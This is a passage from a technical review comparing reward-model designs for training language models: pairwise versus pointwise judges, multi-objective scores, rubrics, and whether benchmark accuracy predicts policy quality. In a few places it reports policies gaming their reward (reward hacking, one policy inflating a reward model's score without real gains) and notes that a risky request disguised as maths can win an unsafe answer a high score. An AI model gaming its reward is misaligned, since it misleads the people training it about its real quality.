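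Even after training, the pairwise judge changed its verdict on up to 20% of pairs when the answers were swapped. The pointwise judge scores each answer alone, so order can't affect it, but it gave both answers the same score about 9% of the time. The pointwise judge was more accurate when a verdict had to hold in both orders, so reading the answers together didn't make up for the pairwise judge's inconsistency.

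To look for a different weakness, Tripathi and colleagues had four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judge pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or mistakes, and ran the judges again.

Rewriting one answer overturned the pairwise verdict about 35% of the time, but changed which answer had the higher pointwise score only 9% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the smallest models. Every pairwise verdict combined judgments from both answer orders, so averaging out position bias doesn't stop tone from affecting a judge's verdict.

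These flips aren't all errors. A reader might reasonably prefer a clearer or more confident answer, and the researchers measured only whether the verdict changed. To test whether verdicts were right, they wrote prompts for their other experiment with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When an answer that broke one or two rules sounded assertive, pairwise judges often preferred it to an answer that followed all three, while the accuracy of pointwise judges barely changed.

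When both answers followed every rule, the judges gave them equal pointwise scores in 85% to 93% of pairs. In pairwise judging, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although ties were allowed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model gave two sets of answers average scores that differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, and often picked a different winner when it judged the same pair again.

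Part of the pointwise advantage may come from coarse scores. If a judge gives most decent answers a 6 out of 7, a change of tone won't alter the score, but the judge may also miss a small factual error. The judges in both studies were general-purpose models working from a prompt. A ranker trained on preferences, such as PairRM, may be less easily swayed, though Chen and colleagues found that PairRM was also often confident about answers that meant nearly the same thing.

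### When comparison helps

Jiang and colleagues expected comparison to help most when two answers are close, but this depends on how the answers differ. When they look alike but one contains a definite mistake, such as a wrong step in a proof or the wrong cooking temperature for chicken, reading them together helps the model find the mistake. This fits the large gain in reasoning that Dong and colleagues measured. When the answers are equally good and differ only in style, a pairwise model still tends to pick a winner, and may do so based on order or tone. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of reward models for reasoning, also note that position bias is worst when the gap in quality is small. A developer can discard pairs whose winner changes with the order, but this won't catch a consistent preference for a confident tone.

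Comparison is also more practical with few candidates. Comparing every pair of 4 answers in both orders takes 12 runs, and 16 answers take 240, while a pointwise model needs only 4 and 16 runs. *RewardAnything* (2025) points out that comparing every pair takes too much computation to be practical when the judge writes out its reasoning each time. Developers can compare each answer with only a few others, but *Think Before You Score* (2026), which deals with image generation, warns that an answer's reward then depends on which others it was compared with. Showing the judge more answers at a time causes a related problem. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one of three answers shown to Llama 3, the model's preference between the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.

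A pairwise ranker suits tasks that only require choosing between answers to the same prompt, such as best-of-N sampling or labelling pairs for DPO. A developer can't use it to find which prompts the policy handles badly, or to judge whether the best of five answers is good enough to keep. Those uses need scores that are comparable across prompts, which a model trained on ratings, such as Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, is designed to give.

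## One overall score against several separate scores

ArmoRM scored higher on RewardBench than the single-score model it was built on, but its added layers were also trained on extra data, which may explain some of the gain. Nvidia's data allows a fairer comparison of several scores against one because it includes both ratings and preference choices for the same answers.

### Ratings and choices for the same answers

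For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had labellers rate both answers in each HelpSteer2 pair from 0 to 4 on the five qualities. The labellers then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but could not call a tie. Three to five people labelled most pairs, and the team dropped pairs on which the labellers disagreed widely or showed no overall preference. That left 6,766 pairs for training.

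The preference labels and the ratings mostly agreed. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the preferences also showed differences that the ratings didn't show.

The team trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of label. Some learned the ratings by regression, predicting either all five qualities or helpfulness alone. Others learned the choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. The usual form of that loss ignores how strong a preference is, so the team also tried multiplying it by the strength m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

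loss = m × log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. Pairs with a strong preference therefore change the model more.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, usual loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
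| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Pairwise Justifier, trained on the verdict alone | 90.0 | 80.0 |

Predicting five qualities gave a slightly lower overall score than predicting one, but a higher score on Chat Hard. The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch were 0.3 points apart. Both gaps are smaller than the variation Malik and colleagues found between identical runs on RewardBench 2, so neither is strong evidence that one method is better.

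Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little, as long as training uses everything the labellers recorded. The 1.2 points gained by scaling the loss support this.

Combining the two kinds of label helped more. The team took the model that predicted helpfulness and trained it further on the choices, which raised the score to 93.7. They then applied ExPO, which extrapolates the change in the parameters between the two stages, here by a factor of 1.52. That raised the score to 94.1, but the team searched for the best factor in steps as small as 0.01, so tuning may explain part of the last 0.4 points. The finished model returns a single score, while Nemotron-4-340B-Reward returns five.

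The Pairwise Justifiers, which read both answers together, did worst on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that pairwise judging is harder because the model has to judge each answer and then compare the two judgements. Training the Justifiers to write out the labellers' reasons lowered their best score from 90.0 to 88.1.

### Two heads on one backbone

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds of output at once. Their model has one backbone and two final layers, or heads. The first head returns an overall score and the second returns a score for each quality. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

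loss = Bradley-Terry loss on choices + squared error on ratings

Both losses update the backbone, whereas ArmoRM's developers froze its backbone before training on ratings. The pairwise choices and the ratings can come from different prompts. After training, a developer can use the overall score, the average of the quality scores, or the average of both heads.

The ratings should make the overall head less likely to rely on length or technical vocabulary. To predict them, the backbone has to represent correctness and verbosity separately, and the overall head works from the same representation. Zhang and colleagues express this as a lower bound that holds once training has converged:

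average quality score ≥ c × overall score − ε

If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, an answer with an overall score of 2 must have an average quality score of at least 0.8. The proof assumes that answers with higher ratings tend to be preferred. It also allows ε to be large. ε grows with the part of the ratings that is unrelated to the overall preference, so the bound is weakest where separate ratings add the most information. The bound also covers only the average, so correctness could be low if the other qualities are high.

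Pairwise choices can also help estimate the quality scores, because choices are plentiful while careful ratings are scarce (HelpSteer2 covers about 20,000 answers). If choices and ratings are correlated, each choice provides some information about the parameters that the quality scores depend on, so the estimates of those parameters vary less.

The table gives RewardBench scores for models built on Mistral 7B. The choices came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data.

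| Training data | Head | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 choices and HelpSteer2 | Overall score | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| 40,000 choices and HelpSteer2 | Average of qualities | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| 400,000 choices and UltraFeedback | Overall score | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 choices and UltraFeedback | Average of qualities | 76.3 | 80.7 |

These gains are large, but the two-headed model was trained on both datasets, while each of its rivals was trained on only one. In a better-controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues derived the choices from HelpSteer2's ratings, so the second head added no new labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average of the quality scores rose from 51.3 to 56.8. This suggests a benefit beyond extra data, but both models performed poorly, since random guessing scores 50.

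Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on data unlike their training data. After training on 400,000 Unified-Feedback choices, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 2 billion parameters scored 73.4% on HHH and 71.2% on the MT-Bench votes, while the two-headed model scored 83.2% and 73.4%. In another test, reward models trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 guided a policy on Unified-Feedback prompts, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results in place of human judges. These scores rose steadily under both PPO and best-of-N when the two-headed model guided the policy. Averaging two separately trained models, one for each kind of output, did worse than the plain single-score model under best-of-N because the weaker quality scores made the average worse.

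The two-headed model's advantage was smaller when the reward models were built on Mistral 7B, a stronger backbone. It still performed better, but the ordinary single-score model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts.

The two-headed 7-billion-parameter model, using a gating network like ArmoRM's, scored 89.0 on RewardBench. This is about the same as the 88.8 scored by Nvidia's older model on Llama 3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. The smaller model scored higher on Chat (95.0 against 91.3) but lower on Safety and Reasoning. It was also trained on 40,000 choices that the larger one was not. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.4, matching ArmoRM on the four main categories with far less training data.

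### What single-score models already represent

A model can represent several qualities internally even if it returns one score. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark, MRMBench, to measure this. They freeze a reward model, run it on an answer and take the vector that its final layer would turn into a score. They train a simple classifier to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" from that vector. If the classifier does well on new answers, the vector must contain information about the quality being labelled.

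MRMBench covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer qualities. The easy version has two labels per quality and the hard version has three. The table shows accuracy on the easy version for three reward models and three language models without reward training.

| Model | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Correctness (%) | Average of six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Preference Model on Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
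| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 |
| Bradley-Terry model that became ArmoRM's backbone | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 71.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 68.6 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 68.5 |

Training on overall preferences improved how well models represented most qualities, without any ratings of those qualities. This helps explain how ArmoRM's developers could get 19 scores from a frozen single-score model with little more than linear regression. But no model ranked near the top on every quality. RM-Mistral-7B scored highest in the table on correctness and lowest on harmlessness, below even Mistral 7B Instruct. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference data may cover some qualities poorly, or that current training methods may balance them badly.

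The differences between models are easier to trust for some qualities than others. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which could happen if the classifier gave every answer the more common label.

To see whether these scores matter for training, the team built ten reward models from two Llama models and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. They used each to train the same policy with PPO. For every quality, the reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. However, more preference data probably improves a reward model in many ways at once, so the correlation doesn't prove that representing separate qualities made the policies better.

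In another experiment, the team found the typical representation vectors for each label and discarded training samples whose vectors were far from all of them, expecting the reward to be less reliable for those samples. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while ordinary PPO won 57.4% and a policy trained with the same number of samples discarded at random won 54.3%. The reward model still returned one score, so information about separate qualities can be useful even when the reward doesn't include it.

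### What goes wrong when scores are combined

The method of combining scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. A plain average of the two-headed model's quality scores reached 79.9 on RewardBench, while the version with a gating network reached 89.0 with the same base model and datasets.

When two qualities overlap, each affects the overall score more than its weight suggests. Labellers rate helpfulness and correctness nearly the same, so Nvidia's weights of 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.74 for correctness act almost like a single weight of 1.04. A developer who lowers only the helpfulness weight will change the overall score less than expected.

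Scores for style can also outweigh scores for substance. In their paper on a two-headed reward model, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary multi-objective model on HelpSteer2 and ran it on RM-Bench pairs that share a style but differ in a key fact. The two answers in each pair should have received nearly equal complexity scores, but the difference between those scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, so errors in the complexity score could decide the winner. Training the two heads together reduced the variance to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness.

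ArmoRM and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward both penalize verbosity, which helps when the longer answer is worse but causes errors when it is better. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better answer is more detailed, Nemotron scores 81.0% and the first Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B scores 89.0%. Nemotron leads on the hard pairs, where the better answer is concise.

The most serious weakness of a weighted sum is that a high score for one quality can make up for a low score for another. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. One answer says, clumsily, that air scatters blue light more than red. The other is a polished, technical account of how the sky reflects the ocean, which is false. Here are made-up ratings for both, combined with Nvidia's weights:

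| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but true | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4.45 |
| Fluent but false | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.73 |

The false answer gets the higher overall score, even though correctness has the largest weight. Raising that weight from 0.74 to 0.84 would reverse this result, but the overall score could still rank a different pair incorrectly.

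Setting a minimum correctness score avoids the trade. If any answer scoring below 3 for correctness gets a reward of 0, the true answer keeps its 4.45 and the false one gets 0, however well written it is. But all answers below the threshold then get the same reward, so the policy can't learn that one of them was nearly right. A small prediction error around 3 can also change the reward by several points. A softer rule could subtract 2 points for every point below the threshold, which would leave the false answer with 0.73. Neither rule helps if the reward model gives the false answer a 3 for correctness because it is fluent.

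A gating network can assign the wrong weights even when every score is right. If someone phrases a risky request as a maths problem, the network may apply the weights for maths, and a helpful but unsafe answer can get the highest overall score. ArmoRM's gating network takes only the prompt as input, so it can't give correctness more weight when an answer contains a dubious claim.

### Scoring against written criteria

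Newer reward models often replace a fixed list of qualities with a rubric, a set of written criteria for the prompt at hand. For a question about a patient's symptoms, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give examples such as naming the right diagnosis, recognizing an emergency and mentioning the usual treatment. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

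reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

With weights of 5, 4 and 1 for those criteria, an answer that gets only the diagnosis and treatment right scores 0.6, and one that gets only the diagnosis wrong scores 0.5. A rubric is still a weighted sum, so style or minor details can make up for a serious mistake unless the weights prevent it.

Nvidia's researchers provide the closest comparison between written criteria and a single preference score. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started with written comments on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model turned the comments into principles with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes". The team kept only principles on which the labellers' comments agreed, which reduced 1.2 million to about 100,000. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to read a prompt, one answer and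 one principle, and to predict "Yes" or "No". The reward is

reward = log(probability of "Yes") − log(probability of "No")

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. The table compares this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on choices between the same answers.

| Model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
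| Trained on helpfulness alone | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on accuracy alone | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, with one chosen for each test category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

The full method beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. But the researchers chose a principle to suit each category of test question, and the Bradley-Terry model was given none. When they used accuracy as the principle for every question, the lead shrank to 3.4 and 2.0 points. In that setting, training on many principles instead of helpfulness alone added 2 points on RM-Bench and nothing on JudgeBench. Much of the advantage on JudgeBench therefore came from matching the principle to the question, which a developer can do only if they know the right criterion for a prompt.

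The improvement was largest on RM-Bench's hard pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model led on the easy pairs, 89.2 to 85.5. A generative version that reasons before answering scored higher still on RM-Bench (86.2) and JudgeBench (81.4). However, it scored 83.8 to the faster model's 91.6 on a set of 487 pairs that tests qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. Wang and colleagues suspect that training models to reason makes them focus on correctness at the expense of other qualities.

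The quality of the criteria matters too. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model mainly needs to rank the best answers correctly, because training makes high-scoring answers exponentially more likely. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then improve it by comparing two strong answers and adding criteria that told them apart. On medical prompts, the policy won 10.8% of comparisons against Qwen3-8B before training and 21.7% after training with the first rubrics. One round of refinement with strong answers raised this to 26.5%, and four rounds with more varied answers raised it to 34.4%. Training the policy to imitate a stronger model's answers gave 25.8%, which the rubrics beat only after refinement with strong answers.

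The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to judge those comparisons, so that the rubrics and the final test would reflect the same preferences. The policy's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, rose less, from 0.30 to 0.35. The experiment shows that better rubrics train better policies, but it included no Bradley-Terry model for comparison.

Rubrics share some problems with fixed lists of qualities. *CDRRM* (2026) finds that automatically written criteria often overlap. As with Nvidia's helpfulness and correctness scores, the overlap gives one quality extra weight. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tries to keep the reasons for a verdict visible by comparing two answers on each criterion separately and combining the results outside the model.

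No list of criteria can be complete, either. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some possible true reward that the set does not capture at all. This applies to ArmoRM's 19 objectives as much as to a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by adding criteria during training, drawn from comparisons between answers from the current policy and a control policy. An overall preference score has an advantage here because labellers can prefer an answer for reasons that nobody has listed as criteria.

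## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Most of the comparisons so far measure how often a reward model ranks answers correctly. Developers want a reward model that improves a policy, but more accurate ranking doesn't always do that. The closest thing to a direct comparison of PairRM and ArmoRM is a 2024 experiment in which one team used each of them to label training data for the same policy.

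### PairRM's labels against ArmoRM's

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced SimPO, a method related to DPO, and tried it on Llama 3 8B Instruct. As in Snorkel AI's experiment, PairRM ranked five of the policy's answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The team later retrained the policy with ArmoRM ranking the answers instead. They did this with SimPO, DPO and seven other methods, which all learn directly from labelled answers but use different losses.

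| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM's labels (%) | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM's labels (%) | Arena-Hard, PairRM's labels (%) | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
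| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 29.3 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. Before this training, the policy scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.3% on Arena-Hard. All nine methods did better with ArmoRM's labels, by an average of 7.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.7 on Arena-Hard. SimPO's average answer shrank from 1,825 to 1,777 characters, so longer answers don't explain its gain. KTO, which doesn't need its answers in pairs, gained only 1 point, which could be chance.

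The Arena-Hard gains are less certain. SimPO's score with PairRM's labels had a 95% confidence interval of 32.0% to 35.9%, and its score with ArmoRM's labels was 36.5%, just above that range. SimPO's MT-Bench scores didn't change, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues found that it separates the methods poorly.

Versions of GPT-4 judge all three benchmarks, and both reward models learned partly from GPT-4's ratings. Tests with fixed answers don't depend on GPT-4's judgement. The average score on six such tests, which cover areas such as general knowledge, common sense and maths, also rose for all nine methods, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. But SimPO made the policy worse at maths with either set of labels. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 68.7% before training to 50.7% with PairRM's labels and 55.7% with ArmoRM's.

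### What else changed with the labels

PairRM and ArmoRM differ in size, design, base model, training data and the length of answer they accept. Any of these differences could have produced the gain.

SimPO's own settings changed too. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (L_chosen − L_rejected) − γ)

where L is the average log-probability that the policy gives to each token of an answer. The target is a gap of at least γ/β between the two averages. With PairRM's labels, β was 2.5 and γ was 1.4, so the target gap was 0.56. With ArmoRM's labels, β was 10 and γ was 3, so the target fell to 0.30, but the loss rose more steeply when the policy missed it. These changes may explain part of SimPO's 9-point gain, though not the gains of the other eight methods.

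The learning rate alone can make a large difference. When Meng and colleagues halved it and trained on ArmoRM's labels again, SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.6%, almost the same as with PairRM's labels at the full rate. The policy also kept nearly all of its maths ability at the lower rate. The training method made an even larger difference, with win rates on ArmoRM's labels ranging from 33.9% to 53.7% across the nine methods.

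ArmoRM and the policy also both come from Llama 3 8B, which could have made ArmoRM's judgements more useful to this policy. A shared origin isn't essential, because ArmoRM's labels also worked for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Training on them with SimPO raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and moved it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena. The Chatbot Arena result is the best evidence that ArmoRM's labels lead to answers people prefer, but there was no version of Gemma trained on PairRM's labels for comparison.

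### Accurate scores that are too close together

SimPO and DPO use only the order of the answers, but PPO uses their scores, so the distance between scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this distance with the reward variance. For a given prompt, this is the average squared difference between the reward of an answer the policy is likely to write and the policy's average reward.

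Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. Here are made-up scores from two reward models:

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with close scores | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Less accurate, with spread-out scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

The accurate model scores answer A 0.01 above average and the less accurate model scores it 0.50 above average, so PPO pushes the policy towards A only one-fiftieth as strongly with the accurate model. The less accurate model ranks B and C in the wrong order, but this does little harm because both score below average and become less likely.

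Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale for a fair comparison. A reward model can still have low variance after this rescaling if its large differences in score are between answers that the policy almost never writes.

They prove a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to

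(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to one-eighth doubles it. The limit applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward model's score. However, the proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps, which real training doesn't have.

The team therefore tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model. Because human judges were too expensive, the team treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of answers written by the policy itself. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking. The table leaves out two of the first five.

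| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the prompts, the policy's gain in true quality, as defined by ArmoRM's scores, had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps between its scores ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, one of the less accurate models also worked better than the original ArmoRM.

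The negative correlation is partly due to a reward model that Razin and colleagues designed to improve the policy slowly. They point out that accuracy can be a better guide with other sets of reward models. The best predictor was the average of accuracy and variance, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because a policy trained with a less accurate model stops improving sooner and can get worse.

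In another experiment, the team trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but the higher scores didn't bring higher true quality. That model was also the least accurate of the four on RewardBench.

Variance doesn't affect best-of-N, which keeps the top answer whether it leads by 0.01 or by 0.50, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method. ArmoRM had a lower variance on Pythia's answers than any of the five models trained on its preferences. It may therefore be better suited to ranking answers, as in the SimPO experiment, than to supplying rewards for PPO, though this is a guess based on one small policy.

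### Earlier signs that accuracy isn't enough

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 models, which are small by current standards, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many stages of its training and compared the policies trained with these versions, whose accuracies ranged from 44% to 77%.

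They suspect that the most accurate reward models were overfitted. The spread of the rewards may be part of the reason, since the most successful reward models for relevance and completeness gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones. For factuality, though, the most successful one gave less varied rewards. The evidence is weak because other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate, scored the finished policies. The study covered one dataset and one reward model architecture.

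Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give better evidence on size. They built four reward models from Tulu 2, a family of open models based on Llama 2. Each reward model takes one answer at a time and returns a single score. They trained two models with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, one of each size on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mix of six datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

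| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

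With UltraFeedback as the training data, the larger reward model raised the best-of-16 average by 4.2 points but the overall average after PPO by only 0.6, mostly by improving maths scores. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the policy with the lowest overall average. All four reward models improved on the policy's pre-PPO average of 56.8, and the choice between them changed the overall average after PPO by at most 1.2 points.

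Larger reward models helped more when the training prompts resembled the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, both larger reward models produced large gains in maths, and the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback model gave worse maths results with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. A developer who wants to improve one skill may therefore get more from a large reward model than the overall averages suggest.

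Preference data had a much larger effect than the reward model's size. Ivison and colleagues trained the policy with DPO on 14 preference datasets, and the overall averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback gave the best result when its ratings for separate qualities were averaged, compared with 60.3 when its single overall grade was used. This 0.7-point difference is small, but it suggests that detailed ratings can help the trained policy as well as the reward model.

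### What benchmark scores predict

A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it chooses answers in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT gave to each question in seven tests, including maths, coding and factual knowledge. The average quality of a model's choices correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. *RM-Bench* also found that reward models with higher scores on its own test chose better answers in maths and code.

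The scores were much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows six of the reward models. Its last two columns cover different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
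|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with the labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the 17 reward models were built on Tulu models and trained on data that included the kind of prompts used in PPO. All nine raised the policy's average score to about 60. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but a higher score made no clear difference to the policy. Accuracy did matter at the low end, where the team had deliberately trained bad reward models by reversing the labels.

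The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices in best-of-16, but they improved the policy much less. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same original Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to reduce the gain. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, which didn't match the PPO prompts, also did worse, though the drop was smaller.

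Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. The cause is uncertain, but low reward variance is one possible explanation, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and give another's nearly equal scores. The team recommends using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from a base model that matches the policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

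This finding doesn't rule out PairRM for Llama or Mistral policies, although its encoder is unrelated to them. PairRM improved both kinds of policy in the DPO and SPPO experiments, which used comparisons between answers rather than scores for PPO. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so they didn't try encoders like PairRM's.

Other studies find a weak link between reward models' scores on general benchmarks and the performance of the policies trained with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO and 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the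 variation in the policies' performance, while scores on the study's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

A benchmark may therefore predict policy performance better when it tests what the policy will have to do. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly claims that its benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. In both cases the benchmark's developers ran the comparison themselves, so independent tests would be useful.

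A reward model can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) compared generative reward models and found that the accuracy of their verdicts barely predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also took into account the reasoning behind the verdicts correlated at 0.95 with policy quality on HelpSteer3 data. This supports the argument that developers should look at why an answer scored well, but the finding concerns written reasoning, which ArmoRM doesn't produce.

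*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights some of a reward model's mistakes more heavily than others when measuring accuracy, because ranking two poor answers in the wrong order may do no harm, while overrating a bad answer can steer the policy toward bad answers. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this weighted accuracy usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

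Some of the shortfall may have causes other than the benchmark. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured reward accuracy on 25,600 answers the policy generated during training. The improved reward matched the true chance of a correct answer about twice as closely as the older one, and the policy didn't learn to exploit it. But the policy gained only part of this advantage, because neither reward gave it much to learn from on some groups of answers.

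### How to isolate the effect of size

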